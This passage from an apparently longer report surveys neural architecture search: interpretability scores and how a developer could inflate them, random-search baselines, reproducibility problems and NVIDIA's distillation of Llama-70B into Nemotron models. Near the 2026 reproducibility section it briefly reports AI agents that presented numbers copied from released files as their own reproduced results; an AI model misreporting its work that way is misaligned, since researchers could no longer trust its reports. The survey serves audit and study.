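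XNAS writes a cell as six whole numbers from 0 to 4, one for each edge. Each number has a one-in-six chance of mutating, so about one edge changes per child. The crossover method was designed for numerical quantities and tends to give children values near those of their parents, but here the numbers are only labels. The 1×1 convolution is coded as 1, pooling as 2 and a removed edge as 3, so crossing a 1×1 convolution with a removed edge can produce a pooling layer that neither parent had.

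### Introspectability

To calculate introspectability, the program feeds the network validation images, which it did not train on, and records every value that every layer computes. These values are the activations. For each class, it averages them over all images of that class, which gives one long list of numbers per class. It then takes each pair of classes and calculates the cosine distance D between their lists, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. Lists that point in the same direction have a distance of 0, and lists at right angles have a distance of 1. With N classes there are N(N − 1)/2 pairs, and the score is the mean:

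introspectability = (sum of D over all pairs of classes) / (N(N − 1)/2)

Take a tiny network with three units and three classes, whose average activations are:

- cats: (3, 4, 0)
- dogs: (4, 3, 0)
- trucks: (0, 3, 4)

The squares of the numbers in each list add up to 25, so each list has length 5. The cosine of two lists is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, divided by the product of their lengths. For cats and dogs that is (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96, which gives a distance of 1 − 0.96 = 0.04. Cats and trucks have a distance of 1 − 12/25 = 0.52, and dogs and trucks have 1 − 9/25 = 0.64. The mean of the three distances is 0.40, but this single score doesn't show that the network separates trucks from animals well and hardly separates cats from dogs.

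In a real network, the lists have many thousands of entries, most of them from early layers. On images of 32 by 32 pixels, a cell in the first stage outputs 16,384 values and one in the last stage only 4,096. Early layers usually respond to colours and edges, so part of a network's score could come from pictures of ships containing more blue than pictures of deer.

For one of their datasets, which has 120 classes, Carmichael and colleagues weighted the distance between each pair of classes by how closely the two are related in WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of meaning. They wanted to penalise networks more for placing unrelated classes close together than for doing the same with related ones, but the formula as written does the opposite. Classes two steps apart in the hierarchy get a weight of 1/3, and classes nine steps apart get 1/10. Moving the related pair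 0.3 further apart therefore adds 0.1 to the sum, while moving the unrelated pair the same distance adds only 0.03.

### Results with and without the second objective

Carmichael and colleagues ran the search with both objectives and then with accuracy alone. They used CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and ImageNet-16-120, which has 120 classes of images shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels. Hypervolume, in the last row, is the area between the front and the point for a network that guesses at random and has no introspectability. A larger hypervolume means a better set of options.

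| Measure | CIFAR-10, accuracy only | CIFAR-10, both objectives | ImageNet-16-120, accuracy only | ImageNet-16-120, both objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy | 87.7% | 87.9% | 47.8% | 47.3% |
| Median accuracy | 84.3% | 74.6% | 44.9% | 39.1% |
| Highest introspectability | 0.328 | 0.552 | 0.301 | 0.317 |
| Median introspectability | 0.077 | 0.196 | 0.053 | 0.104 |
| Hypervolume | 0.237 | 0.293 | 0.099 | 0.111 |

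On CIFAR-10, adding the second objective raised the highest introspectability by about two-thirds, to 0.552. The best accuracy, 87.9%, differed by only 0.2 points, which is too little to mean much because the researchers didn't report how much results vary between repeated searches. The two best figures belong to different networks, at opposite ends of the front, and some networks with high introspectability classified no better than chance. Median accuracy fell by almost ten points because NSGA-II is designed to keep networks all along the front.

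The strongest result comes from one of the three datasets. On ImageNet-16-120, the highest introspectability rose by only 0.016. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it rose from 0.353 to 0.390 with no change in the best accuracy.

The CIFAR-10 accuracies are low because each candidate trained for only 12 passes through the data. When Carmichael and colleagues quadrupled the most accurate network's filters and trained it for 200 passes, its error fell to 4.45%, compared with 3.85% for the best network from NSGA-Net. They didn't report how enlarging the network affected its introspectability, so the score they selected for may not describe the network a developer would use.

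Introspectability can also be used as a penalty during training, because gradient descent can adjust weights to raise it. Combining this with the two-objective search gave the highest introspectability score on CIFAR-10, 0.654, with a best accuracy of 87.7%. But it slowed training by several orders of magnitude.

### Pooling, size and corrupted labels

On all three datasets, the more accurate networks on the front had more convolution layers and fewer pooling layers, while those with high introspectability had the reverse. This pattern is the closest thing to a design rule in XNAS, since a developer could trade one property for the other by swapping layer types.

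Pooling layers have no weights, so the networks with high introspectability were also smaller. They trained faster and had a smaller gap between their accuracy on training images and on new ones. It is therefore hard to tell whether the search found networks that represent classes more clearly or just small networks, which an ordinary penalty on parameters would have found with less computation. Comparing networks with equal parameter counts would help to settle this, but Carmichael and colleagues didn't report such a comparison.

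They tested whether the score predicts anything useful to someone checking a model. They mislabeled 20% of the CIFAR-10 samples, then ranked the samples by how well the network's activations matched its class averages. In the fifth of the samples that matched worst, the detection rate for wrong labels was about 20% higher for networks with high introspectability than for those with low introspectability.

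A related test used the same match with class averages to measure the network's confidence in its answers. This measure was more reliable than the usual one, the probability that the network gives its chosen class, but only in networks with an introspectability above 0.18. The median network from the accuracy-only search had an introspectability of only 0.077.

The distances between classes also showed which classes a network confused. In networks with high introspectability, the closeness of two classes correlated at 0.85 with how often the network confused them, compared with 0.59 in networks with low introspectability. One network placed two classes unusually close together and often confused them. The researchers trained it further with an extra penalty on that pair, which reduced the confusion somewhat. They concluded that the method is better at finding such faults than at fixing them.

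These are practical benefits for an auditor with labelled images and access to the network's internals. But each test uses the quantity that the search maximised, or one very close to it, and only a program reads the representations. An auditor with labelled images could also count how often the network confuses classes without examining its internals.

### Whether separable classes help people

A network can represent different classes in clearly separate ways and still compute those representations in a way nobody can follow. Introspectability is only a proxy for human understanding, and such proxies need to be tested on people.

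Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, included people in the search. They trained 500 decision trees for each dataset and considered only those above a set accuracy. Then they timed machine-learning researchers working out a tree's prediction for an example, and used a statistical model based on these times to choose the next tree to test. Response times fell over ten rounds.

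The trees that people handled fastest differed between tasks. For data on whether mushrooms are poisonous, the search settled on a tree with the fewest nodes and the shortest paths. For census data on income, it settled on one that used the fewest features. Lage and colleagues called these results trends. An earlier pilot with online workers had failed because the workers' times varied too much. In simulations, the best model under one proxy sometimes ranked far down the list under another. Measuring the right quantity on a few examples could give a better ranking than measuring the wrong one exactly.

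If no single proxy works even for decision trees, there is little reason to assume that cosine distance works for image networks. Carmichael and colleagues partly accept this. They describe introspectability as a surrogate for some aspects of interpretability, meant for technical users, and warn against treating it as a full measure of fairness, trust or reliability, but they report no tests of it with people.

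Asking people to judge every candidate would be impractical. If each generation on CIFAR-10 produced 64 new networks, the search scored about 2,200 in total, compared with ten trees in a run by Lage and colleagues. People could instead judge the few dozen networks on the final front. Nobody can work through an image network by hand, so they would need a different task, such as predicting which images it will get wrong.

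Carmichael and colleagues also concede that someone with access to the model can raise the score without making anything clearer, for example by adding useless blocks that the network bypasses after the final output. In the three-unit example, suppose a developer adds one unit per class that outputs 10 for its own class and 0 for the others, and connects its output to nothing. The list for cats becomes (3, 4, 0, 10, 0, 0), and the other two lists change in the same way. The distances rise to 0.81, 0.90 and 0.93, and the score rises from 0.40 to 0.88, although the network reaches every answer as before.

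XNAS couldn't do this, because its search space contains no such blocks. But the developer would have a reason to add them if a regulator or customer required a minimum score. An auditor would have to recalculate the score after removing every unit that doesn't affect the output.

### The dispute over the trade-off

Carmichael and colleagues found a trade-off between accuracy and introspectability that was stronger on harder tasks. Rudin and Radin had argued in 2019 that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is a false dichotomy, a position close to that of Grote and Buchholz. Carmichael and colleagues replied that they had compared models of one class in one search space, while Rudin and Radin had compared different classes of model, such as a neural network and a short list of rules.

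The reply is reasonable, and it limits what XNAS can show. A front drawn inside NAS-Bench-201 gives the price of introspectability for someone who has already decided to use these convolutional cells. It can't reveal whether a different kind of model would be both clearer and as accurate. The trade-off is also with introspectability, which may not be what Rudin means by interpretability at all. (Researchers have drawn a similar frontier between capability and interpretability for transformers, using circuit size as the measure.)

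In 2023 Li and King challenged the trade-off in *Neural Architecture Search for Explainable Networks*, which introduced a search called NASXNet. Their networks end in a prototype layer, which compares patches of an image with patches stored from training images, so a person can see, for example, that a bird was labelled a sparrow because its wing resembled a stored one. The search designs the layers that feed this one, and it selects only for accuracy. On CIFAR-10 the resulting network reached 97.1%, against 98.0% for EfficientNet-B6, the best ordinary network they tested, and it came within two points on sets of bird and car images. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it reached only 75.1% against 87.2%, which is hard to reconcile with their suggestion that there may be no trade-off. They reported no user study. They also concede that the searched layers remain difficult to understand,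 so a person can see which patches the network matched but still can't tell why it treats them as similar.

### Searches guided by expert knowledge

A search in genomics has a firmer target, because biologists already know some of the patterns a network should learn. In *Neural Architecture Search for Joint Optimization of Predictive Power and Biological Knowledge*, Zhang, Gou and colleagues (2019) searched for networks that predict where proteins bind to DNA or RNA, which the proteins do by recognising short patterns called motifs. The reward fell as prediction error rose and as the distance grew between known motifs and the closest-matching filters in the network's first layer. A single number set the weight of the second term. In a test with 216 architectures, a moderate weight made the filters much closer to the known motif with little or no loss of accuracy, while a large weight reduced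 accuracy. Searching for accuracy favoured filters 14 letters wide, while searching for matching motifs favoured 20, possibly because a wider filter can hold a whole motif. To test the score on a motif it hadn't rewarded, the researchers simulated DNA with three motifs and gave the search only two of them. The networks it found recovered the third more faithfully than other networks with equal prediction error. This is better evidence that the score is useful than there is for the score in XNAS.

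Later work used expert knowledge to shape the candidate networks themselves. In *Interpretable neural architecture search and transfer learning*, Zhang, Lamson and colleagues (2023) modelled how fast the gene-editing enzyme Cas9 cuts DNA. Each candidate network corresponds exactly to a set of rate equations for the enzyme's steps, so a biochemist can read the trained weights as reaction rates and compare them with experiments. A genetic algorithm searched the candidates, starting from guesses centred on a published four-step model. On laboratory measurements, the networks it found performed about as well as convolutional networks, also found by search, that had roughly 240 times as many parameters. To predict cutting in living cells, the researchers had to add a conventional network that adjusts the rates and whose weights can't be read as reaction rates.

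Searches from 2025 and 2026 that score the interpretability of the resulting model are hard to find. In *CARL* (2025), "interpretable" describes the program that predicts candidates' performance, not the candidates. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (2025) presents a type of network that an algorithm can break down into simple linear parts, but its designers chose the structure themselves and tested it on small models. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field's methods, still describes architecture search as choosing operations and connections by their performance on validation data.

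## Random search and the reproducibility of architecture search

An architecture search can find a good network because its strategy works, or because nearly every network in its search space is good. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) compared leading searches with random ones to try to distinguish these explanations. On one of their two benchmarks, a form of random search beat every earlier architecture search. They also examined twelve papers for reproducibility and found that none came with enough material to reproduce its results exactly.

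### Weight sharing and ENAS

Training every candidate from scratch takes up most of the computation in a search. One search from 2018 used 450 graphics processors (GPUs) for three to four days. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) cut the computation about a thousandfold with a method called ENAS, which needed less than 16 hours on a single GPU.

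ENAS combines all the options in one large network, and each candidate is a part of it. Suppose a layer can be either a 3×3 or a 5×5 convolution. The large network holds weights for both, and all candidates with the 3×3 convolution in that layer use the same weights for it. A second network, the controller, proposes the candidates. The program alternates between two steps:

1. It adjusts the shared weights on training data, using a candidate from the controller for each batch of examples.
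2. It holds the shared weights fixed, scores new proposals on validation data, and adjusts the controller to make high-scoring choices more likely.

At the end of the search, the controller generates several candidates, and the program scores each on a single batch of validation data. Pham and colleagues retrained only the top scorer from scratch. These scores are noisy. If the batch holds 128 images, like their training batches, and a candidate's true accuracy is 80%, chance alone gives the measured accuracy a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points.

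Shared weights add a further error. *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) explains that they have to work for many candidates at once, so each candidate performs worse with them than it would with its own weights. Some candidates lose more than others, which can change the ranking.

### DARTS and the softmax mixture

Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, did without the controller. Their search puts every available operation on every edge of a cell and learns how much of each to use. Each operation o on an edge has a number α_o, and the edge turns its input x into a weighted sum:

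output(x) = Σ p_o · o(x), where p_o = exp(α_o) / Σ exp(α_o′)

The sums on the left and in the denominator both run over all operations on the edge. p_o is given by the softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to one. The shares change smoothly with the α values, so gradient descent can adjust the α values. The program alternates between adjusting the α values to reduce the error on validation data and adjusting the ordinary weights to reduce the error on training data.

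The result is a mixture, which the program must still turn into an ordinary architecture. In an image network, it keeps the two strongest operations entering each node from different earlier nodes, ignoring the "zero" operation, which stands for no connection, and deletes the rest. Liu and colleagues then discarded all the trained weights and trained the new network from scratch.

This step can change the network a great deal. Each edge in their image cells has eight operations. If seven have an α of 0 and one has an α of 0.5, the strongest operation's share of the mixture is 1.65/8.65, or 19%. The program keeps that operation and deletes the other seven, which supplied 81%. Jha, Moradian and colleagues (2025), in *confopt*, describe how the mixture can perform well while the architecture taken from it performs poorly, largely because it has too many skip connections.

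DARTS needed about five GPU-days on CIFAR-10, compared with 3,150 for an evolutionary search that reached similar accuracy. Its result depended on the starting values, so Liu and colleagues ran the search with four random seeds and kept the cell that did best on validation data after a short training run.

### Two kinds of random search

Li and Talwalkar's simpler baseline was random search with early stopping. It draws architectures at random, trains each for one epoch (one pass through the data), and gives the best quarter four times as much training, repeating this selection until the survivors have trained for up to 300 epochs. Earlier comparisons with random search were weak because they tried so few architectures. Pham and colleagues trained one, and Liu and colleagues trained 8 on the language task and 24 on CIFAR-10. With about as much computation as DARTS, early stopping let Li and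 Talwalkar try more than 300 on the language task and more than 700 on CIFAR-10.

Li and Talwalkar's other baseline, random search with weight sharing, keeps the shared weights of ENAS but has no controller. Each batch of training data updates the weights of one randomly chosen candidate. The program then uses the shared weights to score thousands of random candidates and picks the best. Li and Talwalkar ran four trials, retrained each winner from scratch, and gave the best of the four a full training run. They used the same search spaces and final training procedure as DARTS.

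The language task was to predict the next word in Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, and was scored by perplexity. If a network has a perplexity of 56, its predictions are as uncertain, on average, as a choice among 56 equally likely words. Lower scores are better on both tasks, and the ± figures are standard deviations over training seeds.

| Method | Penn Treebank perplexity | CIFAR-10 error |
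|---|---|---|
| ENAS, published | 56.3 | 2.89% |
| ENAS, checked by Liu and colleagues | 58.6 | 2.91% |
| DARTS, published | 55.7 | 2.76% ± 0.09 |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 55.9 | 2.78% ± 0.12 |
| Random search, as run by Liu and colleagues | 59.4 | 3.29% ± 0.15 |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03% ± 0.13 |
| Random search with weight sharing | 55.5 | 2.85% ± 0.08 |

On Penn Treebank, random search with weight sharing set a record for architecture search. It reached a perplexity of 55.5, compared with 55.7 for DARTS, a tiny lead of about 0.005 bits per word. A hand-designed network with a different output layer had already reached 54.4.

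Li and Talwalkar also claimed that random search with early stopping did at least as well as ENAS on both tasks. The claim is fair on Penn Treebank, because they couldn't reproduce the published 56.3 from the architecture and code that Pham and colleagues had released, and the check with the DARTS code gave 58.6. On CIFAR-10, though, they based the claim on an error of 2.85%, the best of ten training seeds. The average was 3.03%, which is worse than the ENAS figure. With a standard deviation of 0.13, the best of ten seeds should be about 2.83% by chance alone. The ENAS figure has no reported average and may also be a lucky result, so the CIFAR-10 comparison doesn't clearly show which method is better.

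The comparison with DARTS is more reliable because both results are averages. They differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point on CIFAR-10, although Li and Talwalkar appear to have used test error to choose among their four trials, which would make their result look slightly better than it was. The success of these searches therefore came mostly from the search space, the shared weights and the training procedure, and little from the search strategy.

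### Different seeds, different winners

When Li and Talwalkar repeated random search with weight sharing on Penn Treebank using new seeds, the perplexity rose from 55.5 to 56.5. That moved the method from first place to last among the four final results they compared. The architectures selected in the two runs had performed almost equally after 300 epochs, but one improved more with further training.

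On CIFAR-10, six runs of random search with weight sharing gave average errors of 2.85%, 2.86%, 2.88%, 2.95%, 2.98% and 3.00%. The headline figure was the best of the six. Even the worst was slightly better than random search with early stopping, so weight sharing probably helped.

Their rerun of DARTS showed how risky it is to choose a cell early. Of the four cells it found, the one with the lowest error after 100 epochs had the highest after 600, and the one with the lowest error after 600 had ranked third after 100. Liu and colleagues had chosen their cell after 100 epochs.

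### What earlier papers had released

Li and Talwalkar also examined twelve papers that introduced new search methods at three leading machine-learning conferences since 2018. To repeat a result exactly, one needs the search code, the code that trains and tests the final architecture, a record of any tuning, and the random seeds. Six papers came with search code, seven came with code for the final training, and five came with neither. None included the seeds. Ten reported only the best architecture found, presumably from a single run.

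Using the same random seed was not enough to make DARTS repeatable on CIFAR-10, because some of its GPU routines and its data loading were not deterministic. Li and Talwalkar fixed this with a few settings. They couldn't make their own early-stopping search exactly repeatable, because it runs on several machines at once and which candidates get more training depends on which ones finish first. Their experiments took several months and tens of thousands of dollars in total, which helps explain why few researchers had repeated a search.

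### Why the best of many scores is too high

Suppose a search scores N candidates, all with true accuracy μ. Each gets a measured score of μ + σz, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and z is drawn from the standard normal distribution. The search picks the candidate with the largest z.

The probability that one draw falls below a value x is Φ(x), the normal distribution function, so the probability that all N draws do is Φ(x)^N. With a hundred candidates, this equals one half when Φ(x) = 0.5^(1/100) = 0.9931, which gives x = 2.46. In half of all such searches, noise raises the winner's score by more than 2.46 standard deviations. The average is slightly higher, 2.51, because the largest draw is sometimes far above the rest. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the winner's score is 0.3 × 2.51 = 0.75 points too high on average.

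| Candidates | Average of the largest z | Overstatement with noise of 0.3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.16 |

In practice some candidates are better than others, so part of the winner's lead is real. If true accuracies and measurement noise each have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the measured scores have a standard deviation of 0.42. The best of a hundred candidates then leads the average by about 1.06 points, and half of that lead comes from noise.

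Retraining the winning architecture from fresh seeds removes the luck of the original training run, because the random effects of new seeds average zero, but it leaves the luck of the test images. An accuracy of 97% measured on 10,000 images has a standard deviation of 0.17 points, and an architecture chosen on those images may happen to suit them. Only data that the search never used can correct for this.

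Neither safeguard shows how many candidates the winner was chosen from. If the developer reports every candidate's score, readers can count the candidates, see how widely their scores vary, and estimate how much of the winner's lead is due to luck.

### Comparison with the average architecture

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, used an even simpler baseline that involved no search. For each of eight methods, they drew eight random architectures from the method's own search space and trained them with its own procedure. They compared the average with that of eight architectures the method had found:

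relative improvement = 100 × (searched accuracy − random accuracy) / random accuracy

Across five image datasets, the searched architectures were worse on average than the random ones in 13 of the 40 comparisons. Only P-DARTS, a variant of DARTS, did better than random on all five datasets. On CIFAR-10, the average gain over random architectures ranged from −0.48% for NSGA-Net to 0.74%, and ENAS gained 0.01%.

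Yang and colleagues fully trained 214 random architectures from the DARTS search space. The worst reached 96.18% on CIFAR-10 and the best 97.56%, with a mean of 97.03%. Replacing the available operations with deliberately inefficient ones lowered the mean by only 0.18 points. Changing the training procedure changed accuracy by more than three points. With the best procedure, one of eight random architectures reached 98.15%, within 0.25 points of the record at the time.

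They also trained 32 architectures twice, with different seeds, and about 26% of pairs of architectures swapped order between the two runs. An architecture's accuracy changed by 0.13 points on average, which implies seed noise with a standard deviation of about 0.12. That would account for roughly a quarter of the variance among the 214 architectures. The differences between architectures in this space are therefore mostly not due to the seed, but they are small enough that a search that trains each candidate once will often pick the worse of two.

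An auditor trying to explain the odd connections in a DARTS cell should therefore know that a random cell would have done almost as well. But a random recurrent network is very unlikely to count the letters in a^n b^n, so in that case the search, a genetic algorithm that rewarded short descriptions, must have contributed a great deal.

### Benchmarks, checklists and old code

Tabular benchmarks such as *NAS-Bench-101* (2019) and *NAS-Bench-201* let researchers repeat a search with many seeds using little compute, because the search looks up each candidate's published accuracy instead of training the candidate. *NAS-Bench-301* covers the much larger DARTS space by predicting most of the results. However, researchers can tune a method to a benchmark, and success on one benchmark often doesn't transfer to another.

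Lindauer and Hutter wrote a checklist for the field, *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019), which researchers still fill in. The copy in *OptiProxy-NAS* (2025) covers whether all the methods compared had the same data, search space and training code, and whether the researchers controlled for hardware and software versions. It also covers whether they compared their method with random search, did several runs and reported the seeds. Researchers answer these questions about their own work, so their answers still need to be verified.

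Released code also stops working. In *Long-term Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2022), Towers, Forshaw and colleagues had significant trouble running 75% of the search algorithms they tried. DARTS needed a version of a software library that was by then available only for Apple computers. Users had posted fixes for bugs in ENAS in online discussions, but nobody had added them to the main code. Towers and colleagues recommended publishing a container, a file that preserves the code and all the software it depends on, but none of the four methods they graded had one.

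### Reproducibility studies from 2025 and 2026

Jha and colleagues tested seven methods related to DARTS on nine versions of its search space, and the methods' ranking changed from one version to the next. In the versions without skip connections, GDAS came first when the networks were wide and fifth when they were deep. Researchers who each tested only one version could have reached opposite conclusions. Some of these changes in ranking may be seed noise, since each place in a ranking depends on a single architecture.

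They also searched with one half of the training data and trained the final networks on the other half, so the architecture couldn't benefit from having already fitted the same images. They trained each network with nine combinations of settings, because a single combination can suit one architecture by chance.

Recent disagreements are often about published numbers. *CoRA-NAS* (2026) reran methods that predict a candidate's accuracy without training it, and measured how well each ranked the candidates. For eight methods, the rank correlations differed from the published values by more than 0.02, mostly because of differences in procedure or data source. One published figure couldn't be reproduced even with the original paper's released code. Rerunning the same code was much less of a problem than matching the papers, and nine of the methods gave nearly the same values in an independent rerun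 on a different GPU.

Reporting standards have become stricter too. *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025), guidelines from the COSEAL research network, recommends releasing all the code for an experiment, including the scripts that install the software and draw the plots. *LESS* (2026) counts each whole search with its own seed as one replication, so a thousand candidates from one search count as one result. Its main comparison used 16 seeds, followed by 8 more in a planned replication. *QuaNAS* (2026) fixed its procedure before a final test on twelve datasets, but the procedure was recorded only in the researchers' own files, so an outsider can't easily confirm when it was fixed.

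AI agents could make reruns cheaper, but so far they aren't reliable. In *RECLAIM* (2026), which covers machine learning in general, agents reproduced the target result in 72 of 400 attempts. In nine others, the agent reported a number from the released files instead of computing its own. A language model sorted the attempts into these categories, so the counts are approximate.

### Counting every candidate

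Uzun, Timofte and Ignatov (2026), in *Scaling Closed-Loop Feature Channel Configuration with LLMs*, published a full account of a search in which a language model wrote each candidate as a program. The model chose the widths of the layers in an image classifier, and the researchers used its successful programs to train it further. Over eight cycles it wrote 2,000 candidates:

| Outcome | Candidates |
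|---|---|
| Valid score on the intended dataset | 462 |
| Program error | 1,348 |
| No output | 185 |
| Ran on a different dataset | 5 |

A candidate counted as valid only if it had both a score file and a second file confirming that it had run on CIFAR-100, the intended dataset. The researchers say they kept all 2,000 programs with their logs and error messages, and a script that recalculates every figure in the paper from these files.

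The best accuracy rose from 31.4% in the first cycle to 36.8% in the seventh. These figures are low because each candidate trained for only one epoch. The researchers recognised that the top score depends on how many candidates they tried. They put the standard deviation within a cycle at about 3 points. With that spread, the best of 462 random draws would be about 31%, so 36.8% suggests real progress. But the errors they report for a model that predicts the scores imply a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, which would put the expected best near 35%. Much of the improvement could then come from drawing more candidates.

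The average of each cycle's five best candidates also rose over the cycles, which is better evidence that the search improved. Still, the researchers ran the search only once and reported no retraining of the winner from a fresh seed. They acknowledged that a second run would give a different set of top candidates. The detailed records don't settle whether the search worked, but they let an outsider see why the question is open. (Reruns of searches by more independent agents raise further problems.)

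### What an auditor can check

If a developer releases only the winning architecture, an auditor can count its parameters and operations and look for unusual connections. The auditor can also train it from several fresh seeds and compare the average with the claimed accuracy. A shortfall doesn't prove that the developer exaggerated, because an unknown difference in the training procedure can matter more than the choice of architecture. Each further release makes another check possible:

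| Also released | What an auditor can now check |
|---|---|
| Training code and settings | Whether the claimed accuracy holds up under fresh seeds |
| Search space | Whether the winner beats random architectures |
| Search code and seeds | Whether the search leads to this winner |
| Every candidate and its score | How much of the lead is luck, and what the developer passed over |

No one can tell from the winning network alone what the fitness function measured or how many candidates the search rejected. Even the fact that a search took place is uncertain, since an engineer could have designed the same network by hand.

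Exact reproducibility doesn't rule out selective reporting. A developer could run a search with twenty seeds, keep the best result and publish only that seed. An auditor who reran the code would get the same architecture and the same score, and would have no sign of the other nineteen runs. To detect this, the auditor would have to try new seeds or see a record of the procedure that the developer had filed with an outside party before the search began.

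For a small image classifier, these checks take a few GPU-days. Few auditors could afford to retrain a large language model even once, so they would depend on the developer's records of the search, which EU law doesn't specifically require.

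## Searching the layers of a large language model

Training thousands of large language models from scratch to compare their architectures would take too much compute, so NVIDIA searched for more efficient versions of an existing model. Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues (2024), in *Puzzle*, started from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which has 70 billion parameters, and looked for a more efficient replacement for each of its layers. The resulting model, Nemotron-51B, runs about twice as fast as the original and scores almost as well on standard tests.

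The child learns by imitating the parent, but studies of compressed models give reasons to doubt that an audit of the parent also covers the child, especially for individual answers and for refusals of harmful requests.

### From parent to child

Llama-70B has 80 layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. The feed-forward part processes each token (a word or piece of a word) separately. In each layer, the attention part stores eight sets of keys and values for each token and uses them when processing later tokens.

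Puzzle starts with a list of alternatives for each part of a layer. Attention has six options: eight, four, two or one sets of keys and values, a single linear layer, or removal. The feed-forward part has nine: full width, six reduced widths from 87% down to 10%, a linear layer, or removal. That gives 54 combinations per layer and, for an 80-layer model, 54^80, or about 10^138, possible models.

The next step is distillation, which trains one network to reproduce the outputs or internal activations of another. The researchers insert each alternative into a copy of its layer and train it to make the layer's output match the original's. The error is the mean squared difference between the two outputs, divided by the mean square of the original output, so a perfect copy scores 0 and a layer that outputs only zeros scores 1. This training uses about a billion tokens of text. Training attention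 and feed-forward alternatives separately took about 880 small training runs, instead of the more than 4,300 needed to train every pair together.

The program then puts one alternative at a time into the otherwise unchanged parent and measures how much the predictions change, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the extra code length per token from encoding tokens drawn from the parent's probabilities with the altered model's probabilities, and it is zero when the two models' predictions are identical.

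After choosing one alternative for every layer, the researchers trained the whole child to match the parent's predictions and the activations of each layer. Until then, each replacement had received inputs only from the parent's layers, and small errors in early layers could build up in later ones.

### Choosing with integer programming

The choice is a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some decisions are all-or-nothing. Let x(i,j) be 1 if layer i uses alternative j, and 0 otherwise. Each alternative has a divergence d(i,j), a memory cost m(i,j) and a running time t(i,j). With limits M on memory and T on time, the program has to

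minimise Σ d(i,j) · x(i,j)

subject to Σ m(i,j) · x(i,j) ≤ M and Σ t(i,j) · x(i,j) ≤ T, with exactly one alternative per layer.

The full version also sets a minimum number of tokens per second. The researchers measured running times on the target GPU because counts of arithmetic operations predict speed poorly.

Take a model with three layers and these invented figures:

| Option | Time | Memory | Divergence, layer 1 | Divergence, layer 2 | Divergence, layer 3 |
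|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 4 ms | 4 GB | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shrink | 3 ms | 1 GB | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Remove | 0 ms | 0 GB | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

The original takes 12 ms and 12 GB, and the limits are 8 ms and 6 GB. There are 27 combinations, including these four:

| Layers 1, 2 and 3 | Divergence | Time | Memory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink, keep, shrink | 0.03 | 10 ms | 6 GB | Too slow |
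| Keep, keep, remove | 0.05 | 8 ms | 8 GB | Too large |
| Shrink, keep, remove | 0.07 | 7 ms | 5 GB | Chosen |
| Shrink, shrink, shrink | 0.11 | 9 ms | 3 GB | Too slow |

The winner treats all three layers differently. Its total divergence of 0.07 is the sum of the divergences that the program measured for each replacement separately. If shrinking layer 1 makes layer 3 more important, the true divergence will be higher.

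For the real model, a solver finds a good solution within seconds. An auditor with the table of scores and resource requirements could therefore rerun this step and check whether the stated limits lead to the released structure.

The search strategy mattered far more here than in the image-network searches, where random architectures did almost as well. Before whole-model training, the chosen architecture scored 78.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, while an equally fast architecture chosen by an algorithm that settled one layer at a time scored 70.7%. After ten billion tokens of training, a random selection from the same library of replacements reached 66.0%, compared with 79.7% for Nemotron-51B.

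The way a developer scores replacements also affects which abilities the model keeps. For a smaller Llama model, Bercovich and colleagues scored replacements by their accuracy on half of the MMLU subjects instead of by divergence. Accuracy on the other half rose from 64.9% to 66.2%, but the score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of ten, fell from 8.06 to 7.57.

### Nemotron-51B and Nemotron-49B

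Nemotron-51B kept 98.4% of its parent's score, averaged over eleven benchmarks. It produced 1.76 to 2.17 times as many tokens per second per GPU as its parent, depending on input and output lengths. Whole-model distillation used 45 billion tokens, about 0.3% of the 15 trillion used to train the parent.

The first five rows below are among the eleven benchmarks. The last three come from RULER, which tests how well a model uses long texts and is not included in the average.

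| Test | Llama-3.1-70B | Nemotron-51B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 81.7 | 80.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 92.0 | 91.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 75.9 | 73.8 |
| XLSum (summaries) | 33.9 | 31.6 |
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 8.93 | 8.99 |
| RULER, 16,384 tokens | 91.1 | 87.7 |
| RULER, 32,768 tokens | 89.4 | 78.5 |
| RULER, 65,536 tokens | 78.1 | 11.6 |

At 65,536 tokens, the child model had lost almost all of an ability that the parent model still had. The researchers had distilled it on texts of at most about 8,000 tokens. They reported the decline in full in an appendix, but a reader who saw only the 98.4% figure would not have expected it.

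They corrected this in Nemotron-49B, which they made from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct under the same memory and speed limits. The reported speedup was again up to 2.17 times. It regained 99.6% of its parent's score on MMLU and MT-Bench after 8.7 billion tokens of distillation. Another ten billion tokens of longer texts brought it to 98.3% of the parent's RULER score at 64,000 tokens and 95.0% at 128,000.

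The amount of computation varies widely across the layers of Nemotron-51B. Layers 16 to 42 keep the parent model's full computation. The search cut both attention and feed-forward parts in the layers before them, and mostly attention in the layers after them. When the researchers repeated the search for a range of speeds, it removed attention from some layers entirely, even when the speed requirement was lenient, but never removed a whole feed-forward part.

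### Models from 2025 and 2026

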